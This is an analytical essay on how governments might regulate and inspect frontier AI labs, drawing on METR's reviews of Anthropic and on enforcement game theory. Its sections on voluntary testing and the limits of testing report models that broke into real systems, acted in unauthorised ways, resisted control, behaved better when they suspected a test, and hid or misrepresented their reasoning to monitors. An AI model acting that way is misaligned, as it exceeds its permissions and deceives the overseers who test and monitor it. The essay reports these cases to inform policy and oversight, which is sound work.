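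Schlangen is right that the wording is broad. Supporters of a pause may welcome the breadth, since they want to stop labs before they reach superintelligence. But unlike the pause, the ban on precursor traits has no end date, and it applies to anyone who possesses such a system as well as to the lab that built it. A narrower rule could forbid labs to develop more capable versions and leave the models already in use to ordinary regulation.

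### Recursive self-improvement

Later, in November, Casar called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He thought it might attract some Republicans. METR, an independent evaluator, had just reported that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Schlangen, the full Sanders bill mentions recursive self-improvement once and never defines it.

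Recursive self-improvement is difficult to define because AI already does much of the routine work of AI research. Lorica (*Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, 2026) distinguishes an AI system that makes one limited improvement from one that improves the process for finding further improvements. He asks whether a coding agent that speeds up a training pipeline would count, and whether it would if it also ran the experiments and picked the best results. The pipeline is itself part of the process for making the next model, so the same work could fit both categories.

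ControlAI avoids the distinction by saying that AI systems should not improve or develop other AI systems at all. This rule is clear, but it would forbid an engineer from asking a chatbot to find a bug in training code. A definition based on human involvement would let AI write code as long as a person approved each experiment, but a researcher who approved 300 experiments a day would meet that requirement with little real involvement.

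A lab's decision to use a model for research may be easier to regulate. Lorica, who is generally cautious about new regulation, finds it more practical to require labs to evaluate an internal model before using it to develop its successor. This requirement would work like a licence for a particular use, and inspectors could check whether the lab had evaluated the model before giving it access to research tools. Officials would still need a standard for passing, and Lorica doubts that a lab's own assessment would be enough.

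He is less convinced by proposals to make labs release a model to the public for three to nine months before using it in research. A model that behaves well with customers may behave differently when it can alter the lab's training systems.

### An international inspectorate

A national licence can't stop a lab in another country. The Sanders bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, and OpenAI suggested in 2023 that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

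The IAEA checks that countries without nuclear weapons don't divert nuclear material to build weapons. Each government declares what material it has and where. Inspectors visit the sites, count and sample the material, and leave seals and cameras behind. If a country breaks its obligations, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

Inspectors would track AI chips much as nuclear inspectors track uranium. Governments would declare their large data centres, and inspectors would count the chips and check what companies were using them for. Counting the chips is easier than checking their use, because a large data centre draws as much electricity as a town and is hard to hide. But companies can use the same chips to train a dangerous model or to answer customers' questions, and inspectors might not be able to tell which without records that companies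 and armies want to keep secret.

The nuclear precedent also has a serious gap. The treaty behind most IAEA inspections doesn't require the five nuclear powers it recognises, including the United States and China, to open their weapons programmes to inspectors. An AI inspectorate that exempted the leading powers would miss the labs most likely to build superintelligence.

Even good inspectors can only warn other governments of a violation. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2002, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty the following year and tested a bomb in 2006. A country that broke an AI agreement might need much less time, especially if it had already copied the model to a secret site.

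Such an agency is a long way off politically. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, although technology executives were urging the UN to act, as Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

### Would rivals take the lead?

Trump objects to restrictions, arguing that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". He also says America leads China "by a lot". If it does, it could slow down for a while without losing its lead, so the size of that lead matters to both sides of the debate.

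*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the best downloadable models with closed ones by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched their scores on an index that combines many tests. On December 3, the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Other measurements give a larger gap:

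| Source | What it compared | How far open-weight models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Overall scores on December 3, 2026 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Overall capability since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Barry | Hacking ability, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The table's last row comes from *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI. It compared GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, with earlier closed models. An older analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions but only 4 to 6 months on public ones. Developers can train for tests they have seen, so public scores may make open-weight models look closer to the leaders than they are.

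The three-month figure supports the case against an American pause. If American labs stopped and Chinese labs kept up their pace, the Chinese labs could match today's public American models by the spring of 2027. Chinese companies may also have better models than those they release for download. The gap in hacking is longer, which supports short delays. A lab could hold a model back for two or three months to fix security flaws and still be ahead in the field where early access matters most for defence.

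Raschka notes that American labs may have private models well ahead of their public ones, which would give them more time than his figures suggest. Rivals may also learn from the leaders' products and published research. If so, an American pause would slow those rivals too, though nobody knows by how much. And some of the competition is American. Federal law could require Amazon to get a licence before releasing a successor to Ergo, but it's too late to recall the copies of Ergo that people have downloaded.

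Supporters of restrictions often reply that Washington can hold China back by controlling chips. When LawAI wrote its memo, American rules already required a licence to export advanced chips, and the machines that make them, to China. A handful of companies outside China supply the most advanced chips and machines, which gives the United States and its allies leverage. But Chinese labs have stayed within months of the leaders despite years of export controls, which is evidence against relying on chip controls alone, unless the next advances need far more computing power than China can get.

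Reciprocal inspection would reduce the risk of stopping alone. American and Chinese inspectors could check each other's data centres, and each country could resume work if the other cheated. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, has called for an agreement with Beijing on "basic inspections and safety standards". A short lead makes such a deal more urgent but cheating more tempting, because a few months of secret work could put either country in front. A pause that took effect only when China accepted inspections would answer much of the objection about competition, but under the Sanders bill the United States would pause its work first and negotiate afterwards.

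China might accept inspections out of self-interest, because a superintelligence that nobody could control would endanger the country that built it as much as any other. Nuclear weapons were different, since the first country to build them could keep them under its control and use them against others. Trump's argument assumes that the winner of the race stays in charge. If Chinese leaders assume the same about themselves, they have little reason to stop. Negotiators would therefore have to persuade both governments that control is unlikely before either had built the system that could prove it.

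## How much a regulator can see without the labs' consent

A regulator that counts a lab's chips learns how much computing power the lab has, but little about the models it has trained. Licences, corrective orders and industry tests all depend on someone outside the lab knowing about those models, and labs currently decide most of what outsiders learn.

### What officials can demand

An official overseeing frontier AI would want to know how a model performed in safety tests, which unreleased models a lab is using, what it plans to train next, how well it guards its models against theft, what has gone wrong, and what worries its staff. Some of this reaches a government by law and some by agreement:

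| What officials need | What the law requires | What labs share by agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | Published summaries in California; documents on request in the EU | Early access for CAISI and UK AISI to run their own tests |
| Unreleased models | Summaries of the risks of internal deployment, sent to California | Access to some models, usually close to release |
| Training plans | Notice to the EU of very large models | No regular arrangement |
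| Security | A general description in a published safety framework | Details, if the lab chooses |
| Incidents | Reports of the most serious ones in California and the EU | Labs' own announcements |
| Staff concerns | Protection for some employees who speak up, in California and the EU | No regular arrangement |

California's SB 53, a disclosure law passed in 2025, requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. The lab writes both the assessment and the summary. The EU AI Office has stronger powers. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine a company that refuses, and a developer must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will take more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train. But the AI Act applies mainly to models that companies put on the European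 market, so the office may have no right to examine a model that a lab uses only internally, outside Europe.

No federal AI law entitles officials in Washington to any of this information. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have given them some of it, through quarterly reports on large training runs, including planned ones, and on security and test results. The department never finished the rule, and in January 2025 Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

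A document that a company is required to publish also reveals only what the company decides to put in it. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays a complaint by the AI safety campaigner Nathan Calvin that the framework Anthropic wrote to comply with California's law contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

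### What voluntary testing has found

CAISI's 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI cover major new models both before and after release, and UK AISI relies on similar arrangements.

These arrangements have produced useful results. In 2025 CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a web browser for its user, and later found two security flaws in it. Together, the flaws could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day.

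In its July cybersecurity tests, UK AISI found that Anthropic's Mythos 5 behaved in unauthorised ways. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this and three incidents in the company's own tests partly to faults in the models, including a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A lab might prefer to blame such an incident entirely on a badly configured test, but that is harder when a government tester has found a second case.

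Requests from outsiders can also lead a lab to check its own records more thoroughly. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and reported three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. In August, while gathering transcripts to give to the evaluator METR, staff noticed a set that the search had missed and found a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. A regulator who relied on the July announcement would have had the wrong figure, even though Anthropic had good reason to count carefully before publishing it.

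Labs can end this cooperation whenever they like, and they may become less willing to share. CAISI's staff now report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), so a lab may worry about who else in the administration will read the secrets it gives to government scientists.

The six companies that signed September's accord have agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by December 31, and to have minimum standards for their technical controls by January 31. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

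The public can't easily find out what officials see. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for documents about the voluntary testing framework. The administration reached a deal with the group in September but then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### METR's two looks at Anthropic

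In autumn 2026 METR, a non-profit, published two pieces of work on Anthropic that show how much an outsider's conclusions depend on access.

The first, on October 20, covered the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report. Misalignment is when a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

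The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR got far more access for its second project, a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training data on computing power and performance, and forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave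 it free use of its models for the analysis.

METR's access was still limited. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models itself.

On November 5 METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up closer to 1.3 times or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, again with a lot of uncertainty.

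Readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) can check only part of its reasoning. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had kept the right to say when a redaction mattered to its findings, so readers at least know where the gaps are. But METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

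Anthropic's reason is plausible. If the evidence explains how a lab doubled its pace, publishing it could help every other lab do the same. But this is a much weaker reason to withhold the evidence from a regulator who can keep it secret.

The access also revealed a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it told METR. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but added that it was "plausible we do exceed this factor". Brinsa reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public wording was defensible, but it gave readers little indication of how close the figure was to two.

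METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It also said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Outsiders learned of that possibility almost four months later.

### Models that never leave the lab

One model in the August report, Model 2, did noticeably better than its predecessors on many internal tasks, and Anthropic's staff used it heavily for coding and generating data. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company had no plans to release it and described it as one of many exploratory versions it trains as part of ordinary research.

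By November the gap between internal and public models had apparently grown. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. They said both companies had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

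Nobody outside the companies can check the anonymous sources' claims about control. The evidence that the models are powerful is better. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI denied holding models back. OpenAI said it had new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

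A review timed to a model's release would miss models that developers keep in-house. The 30-day review in Trump's executive order never begins if the developer never picks a date for giving the model to trusted partners. Hassabis's proposed tests have the same gap.

Stricter release rules could widen the gap. A lab that expected to fail a test might keep its best model internal and earn money from it in other ways. Mills reports that some people see this as a solution, with labs offering products for business, science and mathematics without releasing the underlying model. Customers would depend on a model that no official had tested.

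Leaving out internal models also distorts the public picture of how fast AI is improving. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the public models alone could support the view that one model was an unusual jump in otherwise steady progress. Anthropic's internal models make a lasting acceleration much harder to deny. A regulator deciding how urgently to act would want the data on internal models early, but currently gets it last.

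### The limits of testing

A regulator with access to every model and record could still reach the wrong answer, because test results depend heavily on method. METR measured Anthropic's pace mainly with an index that combines many benchmarks. The index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Other reasonable assumptions, about task difficulty for example, give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fit the data about equally well. An official could therefore defend concluding either that the pace had doubled or that it had not.

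Surveys of staff are less reliable still. Anthropic used one in its February 2026 risk report to support its claim that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found the sample too small and the questions too coarse to show much, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion anyway because of other evidence that the model was not capable enough. It caught the miscounted answer only because it had seen unpublished material from Anthropic.

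Testers can also underestimate a model by giving it poor tools or too little time. A model that can't complete a hacking task in an hour may complete it in a day with better software. It is therefore hard to prove through testing that a model lacks a dangerous ability, though a test can prove that it has one.

The most awkward problem is that models sometimes recognise tests. Hygiene inspectors arrive unannounced so that restaurants can't clean up first, but an AI tester can't rely on surprise, because the model may work out from the task itself that it is being tested. If it then behaves better than it would in real use, it can pass a test it should have failed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this as a limitation of its own assessment and says such awareness may be more common than the company believes. People who spoke to Mills said the most advanced internal models had sometimes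 hidden their reasoning or given monitors a misleading account of it.

A model may behave better when it suspects a test, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than bad behaviour. Regulators can compare test results with records of the model's behaviour in ordinary use, when it had less reason to suspect a test. But the lab holds those records, and an office that receives a finished model a month before release has no access to them.

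### Ways to see more

A statute could give officials, or evaluators working for them, the right to inspect a lab's internal records. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would give evaluators that right. In August, an official with the same right could have compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report and seen how close the company's estimate was to two. In October, METR's reviewers could have asked for the monitoring records instead of relying on Anthropic's description of them. The right would have helped less in November, when METR already had much of the internal data and still couldn't narrow its estimate much.

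Congress could also use its existing power to subpoena Anthropic, a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Mowshowitz supports. A committee might obtain the redacted evidence that way, but it would need help interpreting it, since Anthropic's own staff disagree about how much of the speed-up comes from AI.

A right to records works only if officials know which records to ask for. Resident inspectors, who work full-time inside a company as they do at American nuclear plants, would learn what to ask for from daily contact with its staff. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun a voluntary version of this, giving a METR team "employee-like access" because it cannot publish everything relevant to safety. Six METR employees have company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to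 Internal AI Tools* (2026), though Anthropic can still require some redactions.

Resident inspectors would have learned about Model 2 when Anthropic's staff began using it, rather than from a report published a month after the date it covered. They could also have tested the monitoring that the October reviewers only read about. A METR employee did similar testing at Anthropic in March, spending three weeks attacking part of its internal monitoring and security systems and finding several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's list of publications. A similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, whose results came out in October, found further vulnerabilities.

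A regulator would need few inspectors. METR's acceleration project used about two and a half people at a time, so keeping the same number at five labs all year would take 12 or 13. Even if a government needed five times as many, it could afford them. Finding them would be harder, because they would need to understand frontier research well enough to notice what was missing, and any lab would want to hire such people. Years of sharing an office with a lab's staff would also raise the risk of regulatory capture. Rotating inspectors between labs would reduce that risk, but every transfer would make it more likely that one lab's secrets reached a rival.

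Better protection for trade secrets would address Anthropic's reason for redacting. US law already makes it a crime for federal officials to leak trade secrets, and agencies can withhold them when answering freedom-of-information requests. A lab could show its most sensitive evidence in a secure room to named readers, who could take notes but not make copies. In November, this would have let a second group of experts check METR's reading of the redacted evidence, though the public would still have had to trust the two groups' conclusions.

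Anyone outside a lab who reads its confidential material is another target for thieves. METR, an outside evaluator, reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposes two changes to Trump's Executive Order 14409. Under the order, the NSA's director both sets the standard for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models meet it, so no outsider is in a position to catch a mistake. Liu would have the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the AI labs, and they already have secure buildings and technical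 staff. Government agencies would still make the final decision. Liu would also have NIST publish criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that get models early, a term the order leaves undefined.

Both changes would make the existing review more credible but would cause some delay. They would have revealed almost nothing in the METR cases, because the order's tests cover neither misalignment nor the speed of research. The research centres would be more useful if Congress gave them a broader role, since their secure buildings are well suited to examining evidence that a lab won't publish.

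Employees can report things that no inspector has thought to ask about. In September the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade ends. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, publicly agreed. Fortune (2026) quoted a researcher who said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". These warnings are serious, but a regulator can do little with a general fear. It needs to know which model escaped its controls, when, and who decided to keep using it. Confidentiality agreements usually cover those details. More than two dozen people have already spoken to Mills anonymously, so some of them might tell a regulator more if the law protected them.

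California protects employees who report a breach of its AI law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. This might not have helped much in the METR cases. The state forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but an employee who had seen both versions of Anthropic's August report would have had to decide whether "not yet by a factor of 2" was misleading enough to be illegal. An employee who knew about the withheld monitoring examples would have had a stronger case if those examples pointed to a specific danger. The protection also covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, so an engineer who came across the same evidence while fixing a server might have none.

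## When a firm gains by cooperating: the enforcement game

Inspectors and whistleblowers find out more at a lab whose managers want to help. Some managers will help because they share the regulator's aims, but selfish managers can also have a reason to help. In *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, Scholz (1984) worked out when a company that cares only about its costs will cooperate with its regulator.

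### Scholz's game

In Scholz's model, a firm either complies with the purpose of a rule or evades it, and a regulator enforces the rule either flexibly or strictly. A flexible regulator overlooks technical violations and accepts a cheaper method if it works, while a strict one requires the firm to follow the rule exactly as written.

Scholz based his example on two disputes over air pollution in California. In one district, a firm worked with officials and changed its production process, which cut emissions further than the legally required scrubber would have, at a lower cost. In another, a firm fought a similar rule for years, then installed the smallest scrubber the law allowed and ran it at minimal efficiency. Scholz put rough yearly figures on these two outcomes and made up the other two:

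| | Flexible regulator | Strict regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | Firm pays $2 million; 100 tons less pollution | Firm pays $4 million; 125 tons less |
| Firm evades | Firm pays $1 million; 50 tons less | Firm pays $3 million; 75 tons less |

The firm saves $1 million by evading, whatever the regulator does, and the regulator removes another 25 tons by being strict, whatever the firm does. If they deal with each other only once, the firm will evade, the regulator will be strict, and they will end up in the legal battle in the bottom right corner. Both would prefer the outcome in the top left, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

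Repeating the game can give a firm a reason to cooperate. Under a strategy known as tit for tat, the regulator starts out flexible, becomes strict with any firm that evaded in the last round, and forgives the firm once it complies again. Evasion then saves the firm money this year but costs it money next year, so its choice depends on how much it cares about next year.

Scholz measures this with a discount factor, the value today of a dollar in the next round. It reflects both the cost of waiting for money and the chance that there will be a next round. With the figures above, a firm does better by cooperating if its discount factor is above 0.5. Scholz puts a typical company's at about 0.8.

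### A worked example

Scholz's basic calculation assumes that the regulator always learns by the end of a round what the firm did. An AI regulator can't count on that, so this invented example includes the probability of detection.

In each round, a lab gets 3 points for complying under a flexible regulator (R) and 5 for evading one (T). The regulator catches an evading lab with probability p. Once it catches a lab, it is strict with that lab in every later round, and the lab gets 1 point per round (P).

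Evading once gains the lab 2 points now. If the regulator catches it, the lab loses 2 points in every later round. With a discount factor (d) of 0.9, that endless series of losses is worth 18 points today, because a loss repeated from the next round onward is worth d/(1−d) times a single loss. The lab should comply if p times 18 is at least 2, which means p must be at least 0.11. In general, compliance pays if

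d·p·(R − P) ≥ (1 − d)·(T − R)

The left side is the expected loss from being caught and the right side is the gain from evading, each multiplied by 1 − d.

| Discount factor | Points per round after detection | Cost of detection, in today's points | Detection chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 18 | 0.11 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 3 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | −3 | 9 | 0.22 |

A lab's discount factor could easily fall from 0.9 to 0.6. This would happen if the lab valued next year's money at 90 per cent of this year's, then came to believe there was a one in three chance that the race to superintelligence would be over by then. To deter evasion, a regulator who previously had to catch one violation in nine would now have to catch two in three. If the lab thought the race was as likely as not to end this year, it would evade even if it was certain to be caught, unless the penalty was heavier.

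Goodwill therefore weakens as an incentive when the public needs it most. A lab that agrees with President Trump that the race will have only one winner has little reason to care what its regulator will think of it afterwards. Regulators need better detection and heavier penalties to compensate.

Detection is often weaker than the penalty. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar calculation for Indian data protection, in which the fine and the damage to a firm's reputation together cost 35 times as much as complying. A 3 per cent chance that the regulator will detect and punish a breach is then enough to make the firm comply, so an understaffed regulator is a bigger problem than a small fine. A frontier lab may gain far more from evasion, relative to the fine. OpenAI's blueprint would let a lab release its model if CAISI missed the testing deadline, so the check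 would depend on CAISI having enough staff, as the Institute for Security and Technology points out.

Slow detection also makes cooperation harder to sustain. Scholz calculates that a discount factor of 0.8 falls to 0.64 if a regulator takes two years instead of one to learn what a firm did.

Governments can also reward cooperation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) mentions proposals to protect developers from some lawsuits if they take steps such as submitting to audits. Suppose this protection is worth 1 point per round. If only honest labs had it, the detection chance needed at a discount factor of 0.6 would fall from 0.67 to 0.22, the same as with the heavier penalty. But a lab that cheats without being caught would keep its protection too, so the chance needed would fall only to 0.44.

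The regulator in this example never forgives, which makes the threat as strong as possible. Scholz warns that a firm on a permanent blacklist has no reason to start complying, but forgiveness weakens the threat. If the regulator became flexible again after two rounds, the chance of detection needed for the firm to gain by cooperating would rise from 0.11 to 0.58 at a discount factor of 0.9.

Regulators can also discourage firms from cooperating by asking too much of those that do. In another of Scholz's examples, the regulator gets better at monitoring cooperative firms but not evasive ones, and the discount factor needed for cooperation rises from 0.67 to 0.92. If officials used what METR's staff find inside Anthropic to make new demands on the company while learning nothing about its rivals, other labs would have good reason to keep evaluators out.

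A safety standard can also be too low. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models one company that builds a general model and another that fine-tunes it. The first company sometimes drops to the legal minimum when it would have chosen a higher level of safety without any law.

These thresholds are too exact to take literally, but the direction of each effect is more reliable. When Cason and Gangadharan (2006) tested a related enforcement model in a laboratory, people's compliance changed less sharply than the theory predicted.

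### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992) reached the same strategy as Scholz, but started from Braithwaite's fieldwork. He had interviewed executives and watched inspectors in nursing homes, coal mines and drug companies. He found that many managers wanted to obey the law and do their jobs well, even when breaking the rules would have benefited them. Threatening these managers insults them and makes them fight back, but relying on persuasion alone lets cynical managers cheat. An inspector often can't tell which kind of manager she is dealing with, and the same person may be both.

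Ayres and Braithwaite's answer is to start with persuasion and escalate only if it fails. They draw the steps as a pyramid, because most cases should end at the wide base. The left column gives their example from the bottom up, and the right column is an invented version for AI:

| Step | What it might mean for a lab |
|---|---|
| Persuasion | An inspector discusses a weak monitoring system with the lab's engineers |
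| Warning letter | The regulator sets a deadline for the repair |
| Civil penalty | The lab pays a fine for each day it is late |
| Criminal prosecution | Prosecutors charge executives who hid test results |
| Suspended licence | The lab has to stop using the model |
| Revoked licence | The lab may no longer train frontier models |

The severe penalties at the top make persuasion work at the bottom, because each refusal leads to something more expensive. Without them, a firm can save money by stalling and bargaining, since the worst outcome is having to comply later. The regulator seldom has to mention the penalties, so a manager who wants to do the right thing can go on feeling trusted.

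The threat also helps people inside the firm. Braithwaite saw mine safety directors privately tell inspectors about a danger that head office wouldn't pay to fix, and ask them to insist on the fix. A safety researcher at a lab could do the same, but only if management believed that the inspector could make trouble for the lab.

A severe penalty is not enough on its own. Ayres and Braithwaite give the example of a regulator whose only real power is to take a television station off the air. The public would never accept that for a minor offence, so the station can commit minor offences safely. Shutting down a model that hospitals depend on would be just as hard to justify because its developer filed a report late. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that no system can prevent every failure, so regulators would find it hard to defend harsh penalties for isolated ones. *Governing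 AI Forgetting* (2026) modelled audits that check whether AI companies delete personal data on request, and found that very high fines added social costs without a matching gain in compliance.

The FRONTIER Act's July text has this kind of gap between its fines and its emergency orders, and Trahan's corrective orders would fill much of it.

A regulator may not have to escalate to harsher penalties often. Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that after officials fined one plant, other plants in the area responded nearly as strongly as the fined plant. The few frontier labs watch one another closely, so a single well-chosen case might have a similar effect.

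Ayres and Braithwaite call a regulator with great powers and a gentle manner a "benign big gun". A study of 96 Australian agencies found several of these. One was the central bank, which could take over other banks but hardly ever used its powers. The study couldn't measure whether these agencies achieved their goals, so it doesn't show that the combination works.

### A third party at the table

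The same study found that agencies were less likely to prosecute when they oversaw a few companies in one industry, sent the same inspectors back to the same firms, and hired many inspectors from the industry. These conditions help trust develop but also make it easier for firms to capture the agency. A frontier AI regulator would probably meet all of them. It could rotate its inspectors, but that would break up the relationships that make cooperation worthwhile.

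Ayres and Braithwaite propose adding a public-interest group, an arrangement they call tripartism. The group would see everything the regulator sees, join its negotiations with the firm, and have the same right to sue the firm. A firm that wanted lenient treatment would have to win over both the group and the regulator. If the group's leaders sold out, its members could replace them, or a rival group could compete to take its place.

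In their view, some of what looks like capture is harmless. An official who sympathises with a firm may stop making unreasonable demands when it complies, which benefits both sides. Her sympathy becomes harmful if she also stops punishing the firm for cheating.

No AI regime gives an outside group all three powers. METR cannot sue Anthropic and has to accept some redactions. The state attorneys general in the FRONTIER Act could go to court but would have no seat in the talks between a lab and the Commerce Department.

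Secrecy makes full tripartism hard to apply to AI labs. Ayres and Braithwaite want every member of the public interest group to have the regulator's information, but no government would allow that for a lab's training methods or the results of classified tests. A few members with security clearances could read the material instead, but the other members would find it harder to tell whether their representatives had been captured.

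The group might also be too aggressive. Some campaigners gain more support from a fight than from a settlement, and they could punish a lab that was cooperating. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that excluding groups encourages this behaviour. A group that can't see whether a firm is complying will sometimes attack an honest one by mistake, and a group with no influence has only symbolic victories to offer its members. Their reply is plausible, but they present the case for tripartism as theory and call for practical trials.

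*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raises a related concern about any central AI regulator. Lawyers, teachers, doctors and others whose income AI threatens could lobby the regulator to slow the technology down. Congress could make this less likely by limiting the third party's role to catastrophic risks, which would leave groups trying to protect their members' jobs with few grounds for lobbying.

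Researchers have begun to model such arrangements for AI. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) sets up a game among developers, regulators and users in which regulators can also fail to do their job. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds commentators who can investigate either the developers or the regulators. Both studies used language models as the players, so their results are weak evidence of how executives and officials would behave.

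### Rivals, elections and irreversible harm

Scholz mostly treats each firm's dealings with the regulator as a separate game. If the chance to overtake a rival raised the reward for evading from 5 points to 9 in the worked example, with a discount factor of 0.9, the chance of detection needed to make cooperation the firm's better choice would triple to 0.33.

Scholz cites evidence that firms falling behind their peers are the most likely to break the law. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports the same pattern in a game about AI. In each round, a player could move 1 step safely or 1.5 steps unsafely. The prize for winning the race was 100, compared with 4 for an ordinary round, and after the fifth round, each round had a one in five chance of being the last. With a prize that large, a losing player has little to gain from staying safe.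 More rivals probably make this worse. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry's resources among more labs shifts them towards speed.

However, cooperation may be easier when there are only a few labs. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) argues that members of a small group, such as diamond traders, are almost certain to deal with each other again, so they have more reason to protect the relationship. Labs have that reason only as long as each expects its rivals and its regulator to still matter after the next model.

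*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies when two labs would slow down without a regulator. They are more likely to do so when they care more about the future, safety research advances quickly, and the danger of disaster is high. When neither lab is ahead, both pause while AI's capabilities are only a little ahead of safety, but they race once the gap is large, presumably because the wait for safety to catch up is then too long. If this is right, a regulator should try to secure a pause early.

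Elections also shorten the game. Scholz shows that if a firm expects cooperation to become unrewarding, it should stop cooperating some time beforehand. A lab may start cutting corners under this president if it expects the next one to abandon enforcement. If it expects the next one to be hostile, it has reason to stop sharing embarrassing test results now, since the new administration will inherit the files. Officials who block releases on unspecified criteria, as ARI says the current ones do, also weaken the incentive to cooperate, because a lab can't tell whether complying will earn it better treatment. Congress could help by writing the steps of the pyramid into law and letting state attorneys general enforce some of them.

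Irreversible harm is the hardest case for both theories, because they rely on punishment in a later round and there may be no later round. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that some of the worst risks of advanced AI may fall first on its own developers and users. This gives a lab its own reason to be careful, but only if it believes in the danger.

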